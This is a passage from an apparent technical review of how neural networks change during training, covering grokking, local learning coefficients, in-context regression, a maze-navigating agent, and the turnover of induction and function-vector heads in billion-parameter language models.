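One frequency is not enough to separate 37 clearly from 29, because frequency 14 places 29 at 67/113 of a turn, right next to 37. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies. If all five count equally, three of the candidates for 100 + 50 score as follows.

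| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 29 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 21 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The evidence for this algorithm is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Four other training runs ended with the same algorithm, but each used a different set of three or four frequencies.

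### Separating the algorithm from the memorized answers

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could split the output of earlier checkpoints into two parts. The restricted loss is computed from only the five key frequencies and a constant, so it measures how well the general algorithm would do alone. The excluded loss is computed on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed, and it measures how much the network still relies on memorized answers. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them.

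| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general algorithm had no visible effect during memorization but began to have one over the next 8,000 epochs, so it counts as a new computation. The training and test losses both stayed flat while it formed. On the training pairs, the network came to rely less on memorized answers and more on the algorithm, and the loss did not change because both gave the right answer.

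Memorization interferes with the algorithm on unseen pairs. Suppose there are two candidate answers, and the algorithm adds 4 to the right answer's logit while leftover memorization adds 6 to the wrong answer's. The right answer then gets a probability of 0.12, compared with 0.98 from the algorithm alone. If weight decay cuts the memorized contribution to 1, the probability rises to 0.95 with no change in the algorithm. This is roughly what happened during cleanup, when the sum of the squared weights fell sharply. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy on all pairs improved well before the full network's test accuracy did.

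The jump in test performance therefore mostly reflects the removal of memorized answers. However, the restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, which means the algorithm was still getting stronger. Weight decay also did more than remove the memorized answers. In a run without it, the excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the algorithm did not form at all.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found a less clear division between stages in a simpler network without attention, trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of frequencies, all of which grow in strength during memorization. The frequency that starts largest and best aligned between the two layers grows fastest, much as products of small weights do in induction circuits. The memorizing network is therefore already a noisy version of the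 generalizing one. The test loss then drops while the leading frequency in each neuron is still growing and weight decay is pruning the others. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

### Learning while the training loss stays flat

In Nanda and colleagues' network, the training loss was almost zero during circuit formation, so it had little room to fall. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network can also generalize while its training loss is stuck at a high value. This is possible in principle because accuracy and loss measure different things. With 31 possible answers, a network that gives the right one a probability of 0.22 has a loss of about 1.5 nats, but it is still correct if every other answer has a lower probability.

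They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on 768 of the 961 pairs modulo 31. They fixed the settings and the stretch of training to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before starting the 20 runs that they report. In that window:

- Every run got all the training pairs right at every update, and its training loss varied by less than 8%.
- Accuracy on the 193 held-out pairs rose from zero to between 92% and 98%.
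- The share of the variation in hidden activity that depends only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.115.

Someone looking for bends in the training loss would have found no boundary in this window.

The researchers also fitted a separate output layer, or probe, to the hidden units at each checkpoint, using only the training pairs, and never put it into the network. The probe reached 90% on held-out pairs by update 6,500 in every run, while the network's own output did not reach 90% until between updates 9,631 and 11,665. The probe's accuracy does not show how much of the information in the hidden units the network was using.

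More direct evidence comes from a transformer similar in design to the one Nanda and colleagues studied. It was trained on 20% of the pairs modulo 113, and its training loss rose by a median of 33% across ten runs while held-out accuracy climbed to at least 99.9%. Restricting its output to the eight strongest frequencies made it accurate on held-out pairs about 700 updates sooner. The researchers attribute this to the removal of memorized terms, which agrees with the earlier result that memorization can hide a working algorithm.

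These results show that a network can learn while its loss stays flat, but only under special conditions. Apart from weight decay, the training method moves the weights by a fixed distance at each update, however small the gradient. The transformer needed a scale factor on its output that shrank slowly during training. When the researchers held that factor fixed, the training loss fell as usual. With one hidden layer and a modulus of 47 or more, no run met their main criterion, and the networks still got some training pairs wrong. They also proved that the effect can occur, but only from specially constructed starting weights.

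### The LLC of the memorizing and the generalizing solution

The memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the free-energy formula that motivates the plateau rule favours the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proposes that grokking is a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a low LLC. It does not claim to predict when gradient descent will make the move.

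They trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 53 and estimated the LLC from the training data throughout each of 100 runs. The network had 1,024 hidden units that square their input. The LLC rose to a peak before the network generalized, then fell while validation accuracy rose sharply and training accuracy stayed the same. The plateau rule would put a boundary at that peak, even though training accuracy does not change there. The fall in the LLC is also consistent with the network losing its memorized answers. However, the LLC is estimated for the whole network at once, so unlike the restricted loss, it cannot show when the general algorithm began to form.

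Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, which support the proposal less well than the measurements do. With modulus p and K hidden units, the formula for memorization gives at most pK/2, which is 27,136 here. The generic formula for the generalizing solution gives K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896, about three times as high. This is partly because the memorization formula treats the hidden layer as frozen and counts only the output weights, so the two numbers do not measure the same thing. The generalizing solution would have a lower LLC if it used fewer distinct units, but it would fall below the memorization bound only if it used fewer than 344 of the 1,024. Cullen and colleagues present their formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below.

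The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the measured curves. The curvature of the loss, measured by the Hessian trace, followed the LLC closely until the network had generalized, after which the LLC kept falling and the curvature began to rise. During the transition, the Hessian trace, a simpler measure, would have shown much the same change. The final LLC also grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned to generalize, so its value is weak evidence of which computation a network has learned.

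### How far the result carries

Separating formation from removal this cleanly requires knowing the algorithm. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive such progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier points in training, and grokking is the controlled setting where they have done this most completely. Nanda and colleagues describe a version that tries all 56 frequencies, so it doesn't require knowing the five in advance, but it does require knowing that the network works with frequencies. They also needed a lot of manual work for one tiny network, and their measures cannot predict when the jump will come. Nobody has a comparable description of a large language model.

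The delay also depends on the amount of training data. When training included 60% or more of the pairs, their networks generalized immediately. The same dependence appeared in a two-layer transformer trained to predict repeated sequences. With only 512 examples, it memorized first and generalized late. With fresh examples at every step, the training and test losses fell together, dropping sharply when induction heads formed. So on the same task, a sudden drop can mark the arrival of a new computation when data are plentiful. Language models train mostly on text they have not seen before, so the removal of memorization is a poor default explanation for bends in their loss curves.

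Grokking is not limited to arithmetic, and it may not be a single phenomenon. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic data. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a linear network that cannot memorize its noisy training examples. Its test error stays well above its training error for a long time, until both fall abruptly when the network learns a new direction, moving from a rank-1 map to a rank-2 map.

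Memorization doesn't always come first. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on addition problems, some of them labelled with wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models gave the correct answers to nearly all of the mislabelled problems, although they had never seen those answers in training. They began to learn the wrong answers only after step 5,000, and they kept the general method after memorizing them.

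## Replacement of one solution by another in regression and maze models

In some networks a later solution replaces an earlier one, sometimes while the average loss falls smoothly. Small regression and maze models are useful for studying this because researchers can calculate the best possible predictions for the regression tasks and check the network's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the maze.

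### A regression model that narrows late in training

Hoogland and colleagues trained their second transformer, which has two layers and 51,717 weights, to infer a linear rule from examples. Each sequence has its own hidden rule t, a list of four numbers. Each input x is also a list of four numbers, and its label is y = t · x plus random noise with a variance of 0.125. The network receives up to eight inputs, along with the labels of all but the last, and has to predict the last label. The numbers in t and x have mean 0 and variance 1, so a network that always predicts zero has an average squared error of 4.125, and one that uses the exact t has an error of 0.125.

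The plateau rule gave five stages, which appeared in all five training runs with different random seeds. The LLC rose during LR1 and LR2 and fell during LR3 and LR4.

| Stage | Steps | Main development |
|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predictions close to zero, whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Use of the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | Larger errors on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights fall to zero |
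| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | The same collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | None that they could identify |

The boundary at step 1,000 is a good candidate for the start of a new computation. Around then the network's average squared prediction fell to 0.1, while the true labels, without noise, have an average square of 4. The examples could therefore have had little influence on the output at that point, but soon afterwards they clearly influenced it. Other changes had no stage boundary of their own. Early in LR2 the network got better at using the first few examples and temporarily worse at using later ones. At about step 23,000 it stopped improving its use of examples beyond the fourth, but kept improving its use of the first few.

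It is less clear what happened in LR3 and LR4. The network kept improving on typical sequences, but Hoogland and colleagues found that between about steps 75,000 and 130,000 its errors grew on sequences whose inputs had more than about three times the usual variance. Its errors on sequences with unusually large rules kept shrinking, so only large inputs made its performance worse.

This could hardly show up in the training loss. Eight typical inputs have a total squared length of about 32, which rises to about 96 when g is 3. A total that large occurs about once in 39 million training sequences, or roughly three times in this whole run of 128 million.

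During the same stages, many weights in the network's last normalization layer fell to zero. This layer rescales the 64 numbers in the residual stream vector to a standard size and multiplies each by a learned weight. By the end, the network computed its prediction from only a handful of the 64 rescaled numbers. Training used no weight decay, so nothing in the objective pushed these weights towards zero.

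Once a number is multiplied by zero, the later weights applied to it have little effect. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the LLC, but they did not show a causal link. The argument requires weights of exactly zero, and other parts of the network were also narrowing. Near the end of LR2, some attention heads had already begun to attend to fixed positions regardless of the input, and the embeddings had begun to lose part of their range.

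The LLC may have fallen because the network was using the same method with fewer numbers. The continued improvement on typical inputs and large rules fits that explanation, but a pure simplification would have left every prediction unchanged, and the predictions for large inputs changed. Perhaps the discarded numbers held a correction that only large inputs needed, in which case the network lost part of the old solution. Nothing suggests that the network switched to a new algorithm, but this can't be ruled out because nobody has worked out which algorithm it used in LR2.

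Researchers could run an ablation at step 40,000, switching off the numbers that later collapse, to see which predictions get worse. If only the predictions for large inputs got worse, the collapse removed something useful. If none got worse, those numbers were already unused and the later errors have another cause.

### Ridge regression gives way to memorized tasks

Every sequence in that experiment had a new rule, so memorizing rules was pointless. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* studies the case where the rules, or tasks, come from a fixed set of M. The networks had 2.65 million weights and trained for 150,000 steps on sequences of 16 examples, each with an input of eight numbers.

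Two ideal predictors serve as reference points. Ridge regression assumes that any task is possible and estimates t from the examples as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY, where X and Y hold the inputs and labels and σ² is the noise variance. The memorizing predictor knows the M tasks and averages them, giving task m the weight

exp(−Σ (y − tₘ · x)² / 2σ²)

summed over the examples so far, so a task that fits the examples badly hardly counts.

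Suppose inputs and tasks are single numbers, the only training tasks are 1 and −1, and the network has seen one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The memorizing predictor gives task 1 a weight of 0.37 and task −1 a weight of 0.0001, so it estimates the task as 0.999. Ridge regression estimates 0.5/1.125, or 0.444. The memorizing predictor is nearly always closer if the sequence comes from one of the two training tasks, but ridge regression does better if the true task is a new one, such as 0.4.

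By the end of training, networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer behaved like the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as the network specialized. The error was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 tasks, at step 9,200 with 64 and at step 14,700 with 128.

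The researchers also measured how far each network's predictions on its training tasks were from those of the two reference predictors. The networks in this middle range were close to ridge regression at the step where the error on new tasks was lowest, and close to the memorizing predictor by the end of training.

The researchers also analyzed the networks without the reference predictors. They recorded every network's predictions on 512 sequences from a task that all the training sets shared, and looked for the main directions in which these predictions varied over training and between networks. The second most important direction matched the difference between ridge regression and memorizing. Paths of this kind curve even when the underlying process is a random walk, so a bend towards ridge regression is weak evidence by itself. The researchers trusted the bend because the error on new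 tasks changed direction at the same time.

### The evidence for a trade-off between loss and complexity

The study's explanation is the free-energy trade-off, which can favor a simple solution with a higher loss early in training and a complex one with a lower loss later. With few tasks, memorizing should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge regression, so training should go straight to memorizing. With a moderate number, memorizing should have a lower loss but a higher LLC, so the network should learn ridge regression first and memorize later. With many tasks, memorizing reduces the loss only slightly and adds much more complexity, so the network should stay at ridge regression for a very long time.

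To test this, the researchers estimated the LLC of fully trained networks, using those trained on many tasks to represent the ridge solution and those trained on few tasks to represent the memorizing solution. The LLC of the memorizing networks rose with the number of tasks and passed the ridge level at about the number where the temporary ridge phase first appeared, as the explanation requires.

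This is moderate evidence because the comparison is between different networks at the end of training, not one network before and after its change. The LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, so they may have only partly implemented the memorizing predictor. The sampler also had not fully converged for the networks trained on the fewest tasks.

LLC curves within single runs bear more directly on the question. In some runs with a moderate number of tasks, the LLC estimate jumped at about the time the error on new tasks was lowest, which is consistent with a move from a simpler solution to a more complex one. In runs with somewhat more tasks, the jump was weak or missing. The change in those runs happened around the same time as a general decline in the LLC across all networks, which may have hidden the jump. This decline may be the same kind of collapse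 that Hoogland and colleagues saw.

The explanation also implies that memorizing should eventually replace ridge regression for any finite number of tasks, yet the networks trained on 362 or more tasks never made that switch. They may have been trained too briefly. This would fit the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, in which the time until memorizing takes over can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same answers. Limited network size and the late collapse of weights are other possible reasons, and the study reached no firm conclusion. The number of tasks had a similar effect in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), where networks trained on a few Markov chains soon memorized them, while networks trained on many skipped memorization and moved sharply to the general solution.

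### Whether there were ever two solutions

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes instead that the general solution is approximately a cruder version of the memorizing one. On this account, a network that generalizes first just hasn't finished fitting its training tasks.

In the case with tasks 1 and −1, the memorizing estimate after one example with x = 1 is tanh(8y), which climbs steeply from −1 to 1 as y passes zero. The straight line that best fits this curve over the training data is y/1.125, which is the ridge estimate. A network that learned the curve's overall slope before its bends would therefore look like ridge regression first and a memorizing predictor later, even though it was learning a single function throughout.

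On this account, the loss of generalization is a side effect of a better fit, and the change is closer to extending one solution than to replacing it with another. Both accounts predict that the error on new tasks falls and then rises, so the error curve can't distinguish them. An LLC jump at the turning point somewhat favours the trade-off, but extending one solution could also raise the LLC, since a more detailed function may need more tightly constrained weights. The study of transient ridge regression examined only outputs and whole-network LLC estimates, and it proposes looking inside the networks as future work. There would be good reason to speak of two solutions if parts of the network still computed the ridge estimate late in training, and switching off other parts brought that estimate back.

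### An agent that learns where the cheese is

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the free-energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, which is the best possible average reward minus the network's average reward. Their theorems concern Bayesian learning, so they tested experimentally whether ordinary gradient training would also move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

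The network controls a mouse in a room of 11 × 11 cells with no inner walls. The mouse moves one cell at a time and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. In the main experiments the reward shrinks by 2% with each step after the first, so the mouse earns 0.92 if it reaches the cheese in 5 steps and 0.68 if it takes 20. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest.

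Regret stayed flat for long periods and dropped quickly between them. Each flat period had its own policy.

| Policy | Behaviour | Average LLC estimate (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| Corner | Takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 (47) |
| Cheese | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 329 (85) |

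There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly and record the network's probabilities for all four moves in every arrangement. They assigned a checkpoint to a policy when the distance between the checkpoint's probabilities and the policy's was at most 15% of the largest possible distance. The result is not very sensitive to this cutoff, though above 16% the method detects the corner policy too early.

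The LLC estimates come from 25 runs, 23 of which passed through all three policies. The LLC's rise per unit of regret differed between the two drops, so the LLC did not simply mirror the regret. The overall size of the weights grew steadily, without steps.

The drift policy ignores the cheese, so the first drop in regret marks when the cheese's position begins to affect the mouse's moves. The corner policy never moves right or down, whereas the cheese policy does so whenever the cheese lies that way. This is strong evidence of new behaviour in the outputs, because the researchers checked every arrangement. The corner policy is not a necessary step towards the cheese policy. When each extra step reduced the reward by only 1% and the cheese was in a random cell in at least 60% of episodes, the networks went straight from the drift policy to the cheese policy.

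Nobody has looked inside these networks, so the cheese policy could be an entirely new mechanism or an extension of the one that already recognized cheese on the way to the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that such transitions can involve fundamental changes in the underlying algorithm, and they propose estimating the LLC of individual layers to look for these changes. Testing a network that has the cheese policy on a picture of a room without cheese might also give a hint. If it still sent the mouse to the corner, some of the old mechanism would probably have remained.

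In every run, the LLC also fell gradually during the later part of the period when the agent followed the cheese policy, while the policy and the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute the fall to the network learning a simpler way to represent the same policy. This is a clearer case of simplification than LR3 and LR4, because the regression model's predictions on large inputs got worse as its LLC fell. In the maze, every arrangement was tested, so a similar change would have been detected.

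### Inputs that barely affect the average

When the cheese is always in the corner, the corner policy and the cheese policy both earn the highest possible reward. When mouse and cheese are placed at random, however, the corner policy reaches the cheese in only 29% of cases, those where the cheese lies above the mouse, to its left, or both. This failure is clear in the regret in the main experiments because random placements make up 60% of training. If they made up 1%, the corner policy would fail in only 0.7% of episodes and would look almost perfect on average.

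Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent performs well in training but has learned to pursue something other than what its designers intended. An earlier study of the same maze environment found that networks trained only with the cheese in the corner learned to go to the corner wherever the cheese was. In the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate, stopping at step 2,000 would have produced an agent with the corner policy, even though most of its training episodes had the cheese somewhere else.

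The LLC can sometimes detect such a change without the unusual inputs. Elliott and colleagues re-estimated it using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where both policies have zero regret. The estimate often jumped or changed slope when the network moved from the corner policy to the cheese policy, though these estimates were much noisier. A jump like this doesn't identify which behaviour changed, so researchers still need to test the network on inputs where the two policies differ.

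Such inputs need not be rare. Ridge regression and the memorizing predictor differ most when the network has seen only a few examples, and they nearly agree once it has seen all 16. Averaging the loss over every position dilutes the difference, so splitting it by position would show more of the change even on the training tasks. Choosing a test still requires knowing or guessing the competing solutions. Hoogland and colleagues found the regression model's weakness because they tested larger inputs. If they had tested only larger rules, they would have seen steady improvement through both stages in which the LLC fell.

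## Induction circuits in billion-parameter models

Nobody has examined the individual parts of the maze networks, but researchers have followed single attention heads through training in language models with about a billion parameters, although usually at only a few checkpoints. Xu studied three such models: Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, which are ordinary transformers, and OLMoE, a mixture of experts. OLMoE sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, so it uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token. Pythia was trained on the Pile, and the other two were trained on DCLM, a later text collection.

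Xu tested each model at eight to ten checkpoints on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. As in the test for the prefix-matching score, each sequence contains a token A followed by a token B, and A appears again later. Xu divided each head's attention from the second A to B by the attention B would get if the head spread its attention evenly, and counted heads with a ratio of at least 50 as induction heads.

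### An early circuit with changing members

At least three heads passed this screen by 6 billion tokens in Pythia (2.1% of training), 23 billion in OLMo (0.8%) and 20 billion in OLMoE (0.4%). The number of induction heads then changed little, and the final circuits have three or four heads.

The heads themselves changed much more. The Jaccard overlap between the first circuit and the final one was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE, so the two circuits shared about a third of their combined heads. With cutoffs between 30 and 100, the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. In OLMo the overlap was low only because heads joined later, while Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong early heads.

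| Model | Head (layer:number) | Attention ratio when the circuit formed | Attention ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4:4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | 5:7 | 164 | about 50 |
| Pythia 1B | 7:0 | below the cutoff | 113 |
| OLMoE | 7:15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | 6:1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | 9:8 | 25 | 165 |

### Where the fading heads went

Many heads in large language models become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. In Xu's models, the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, 11 to 202 in OLMo and 4 to 176 in OLMoE, and no sink later changed to another pattern. Some fading induction heads became sinks, and others became duplicate-token heads, which attend from the current token to its earlier occurrence.

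To test whether the fading heads still mattered, Xu switched them off and measured the change in accuracy on the copying test. As a control, Xu did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Heads switched off | What they became | Change when the circuit formed (points) | Change at the end (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three fading heads | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B, final circuit | Induction heads | Not reported | −3.8 |
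| OLMoE, all fading heads | Some of each | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, head 6:1 | Duplicate-token head | Not reported | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, head 10:2 | Attention sink | Not reported | −0.3 |
| OLMoE, head 3:15 | Duplicate-token head from the start | Not reported | −3.2 |

The heads that became sinks stopped mattering for copying, but those that became duplicate-token heads still mattered. Both outcomes occurred within OLMoE, so the model's design or training data can't explain the difference. Head 6:1 was repurposed within a single circuit, while Pythia's early heads show turnover.

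The drops at the two checkpoints do not measure strength on the same scale, because the models got worse at this artificial copying test during training. They must have scored above 10% when the circuit formed, since switching off heads lowered their scores by ten points. The finished models scored only 4% to 5%, so a loss of three points is most of their score. Switching off random heads can also change such a low score by several points, which is why Xu compared each result with four to eight random selections. OLMoE is the only model in which fading heads became duplicate-token heads.

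### Why attention scores miss part of the circuit

Xu's screen measures only attention to B, the token that the model should copy. A circuit can also find B by first locating the earlier A, as in the position-based variant of the induction circuit, but the screen does not count attention to A. Head 3:15 in OLMoE never exceeded a ratio of 1 on the induction screen, yet removing it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads.

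The screen therefore misses heads that find the duplicate. It also selects early heads that later drop out of the circuit. Head 3:15 is in an earlier layer than all four induction heads in OLMoE's final circuit, so it could supply them with information, but Xu did not trace the connection. Path patching from this head to the later ones would test whether it does.

### Stable algorithms

In Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, the question is whether a circuit's algorithm stays the same when its heads change. They studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four simple tasks, and analysed the name task, where "Mary" is the right answer and "John" the repeated name, in the most detail. In the finished models, the circuit has three steps:

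1. Induction heads, and in most of the models duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. A second group of heads uses this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, though performance on the tasks hardly changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4:6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Head 5:9 continued sequences, for instance by predicting "12" after "11", until late in training, when head 11:0 began to do so more strongly.

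To test the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to measure how much each step contributed. They divided the effect of the heads that perform a step by the effect of all the heads that could have influenced the same point. For example, if interrupting the second group's input to the name movers lowers the score gap between the names by 3, and interrupting every earlier head's input lowers it by 4, the second group's share is 75%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and did not shift dramatically in any model.

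This is good evidence that the heads changed while the algorithm stayed the same, but the test is somewhat lenient. At each checkpoint the researchers selected whichever heads currently behaved like name movers, so any replacement head was counted. With a share of 50%, half of the effect also comes from other heads, whose role could change unnoticed. Because the measurements began only after every type of head had appeared, they don't show how the algorithm formed. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, may behave differently.

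### From copying to recognizing the task

Some induction heads later become function-vector heads, which produce a signal that represents the task. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the task is "name the capital", and the model can't copy the answer, "Cairo", because it isn't in the prompt. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted that average while the model processed prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Unlike an attention score, this measures a head's effect on the model's output.

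Across seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. In the heads that changed from the first type to the second, induction scores fell as function-vector scores rose. Some heads in the two-layer language model changed roles in a similar way.

Induction heads and function-vector heads also had different effects in the finished models. Because some heads score highly on both measures, Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest heads of one kind while keeping the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way hurt performance on example-based tasks no more than removing random heads did, but removing function-vector heads hurt it considerably. Induction heads mattered more for the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token of context, at least in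 models above 345 million parameters.

Yin and Steinhardt prefer the explanation that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. They also consider that the changed heads may do both jobs, which would make their attention more varied and lower their induction scores. Their main objection to this is that function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal. That shows that the new job doesn't require induction, but not that a changed head has stopped copying. In OLMoE, heads lost the induction pattern and still mattered for copying, so a falling induction score is weak evidence that a head has stopped copying. The claim that the heads gain the new job is well supported. Switching off the changed heads during a copying test at the end of training would show whether they still contribute to copying.

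### Training with copying suppressed

If function-vector heads have to develop from induction heads, a model that cannot learn to copy should also struggle with tasks like naming capitals. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* with a training method called HAPAX, which ignores the loss on any token that an induction circuit could predict. For example, if "D" and "urs" have already occurred together, the next "urs" after a "D" does not count. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

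| After 5,000 steps | Accuracy at repeating random tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.7% |
| Same share of tokens left out at random | 93.5% |
| HAPAX | 13.3% |

The random control shows that the loss of copying came from which tokens HAPAX left out, not how many. The ordinary model's high score also shows how much the test matters, since the model here repeats a whole random sequence, whereas Xu's models had to use a single repeated pair.

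Across 34 tasks whose answers the model had to generate, the HAPAX model scored 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues removed the cases where it did, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models began to improve at about the same time, and function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model. A model therefore does not need to learn to copy well before it can learn these tasks. Weak induction patterns remained, however, so the experiment does not rule out that heads with such patterns later became function-vector heads.

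The result also shows that the early bend in the loss curve marks the arrival of copying and is poor evidence for the arrival of in-context learning more broadly. In the ordinary model, the gain from context rose suddenly, and 12 of the 128 heads quickly reached high induction scores, which then declined. In the HAPAX model, only one head scored that high, and it took 1,800 steps. When the researchers measured the gain only at positions where copying could not help, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model too.

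HAPAX removes the incentive to copy and also trains the model against copying. Only tokens that do not repeat an earlier pair still count toward the loss, and copying an earlier continuation is always wrong for those tokens. This may explain why six of the ten HAPAX heads with the strongest induction patterns lowered the score of the token they attended to, compared with two in the ordinary model.

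Şahin and colleagues also looked for traces of induction before training. They inserted the output of an early layer from step 5,000, which contained information about previous tokens, into the untrained network. The highest induction score in the later, still random layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. Chance differences in the starting weights therefore seem to influence which heads become induction heads. The induction score measures only where heads attend, so this result doesn't show that the untrained network could copy.

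The main comparison uses one random seed, but two supplementary seeds and a 2.8-billion-parameter model show similar trends. The random control covers only the first 5,000 steps.

### Following features with crosscoders

Because a single head can do several jobs and a job can be spread over many heads, researchers also follow features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as "plural noun". A sparse autoencoder finds features by learning a large dictionary of directions and reconstructing each activation from a few of them. Separate dictionaries for different checkpoints are hard to compare because, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes, dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features.

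A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints together. For a token x, it approximates the activation at checkpoint t as

activation ≈ Σ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ(t) + b(t)

where fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on that token, dᵢ(t) is the feature's direction at that checkpoint, and b(t) is a constant. The activity fᵢ(x) is the same for every checkpoint, so the feature keeps its identity while its direction can change. Training penalizes long directions that the reconstruction doesn't need. If a feature's direction has a length of 0.02 at step 512 and 0.6 at step 2,000, the feature probably formed in between.

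Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using one middle layer of each. Some features existed in the random starting network and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. In the smaller model, most of these features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Existing features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions.

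In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, long after induction heads appear in Pythia models. A feature counted as an induction feature only if it responded to the second occurrence of a repeated pair but not the first. A head can attend to the right place long before such a specialized feature exists, so the dates need not conflict.

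A crosscoder can also make one function look like several. Ge and colleagues found three features that responded to long repeated passages. Each appeared and disappeared sharply, in a different period of training. With larger dictionaries, the same concept split into more features, although each checkpoint after step 2,000 had almost exactly one of them. The network was apparently refining when it responded to repetition, and the crosscoder represented each version separately. The sudden appearance of a feature is therefore weak evidence of a new computation unless researchers have checked that no similar feature vanished at the same time.

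Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate each feature's effect on the output, then removed the highest-ranked features. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns formed first, and features marking the end of the intervening phrase came later. Three features took turns having the largest effect. On the agreement and copying tasks, removing a few tens of features ruined performance, and keeping only those features restored it. Removing random features did much less damage on the one agreement task where they tested it. On the name task, keeping only the top features was not enough to restore performance.

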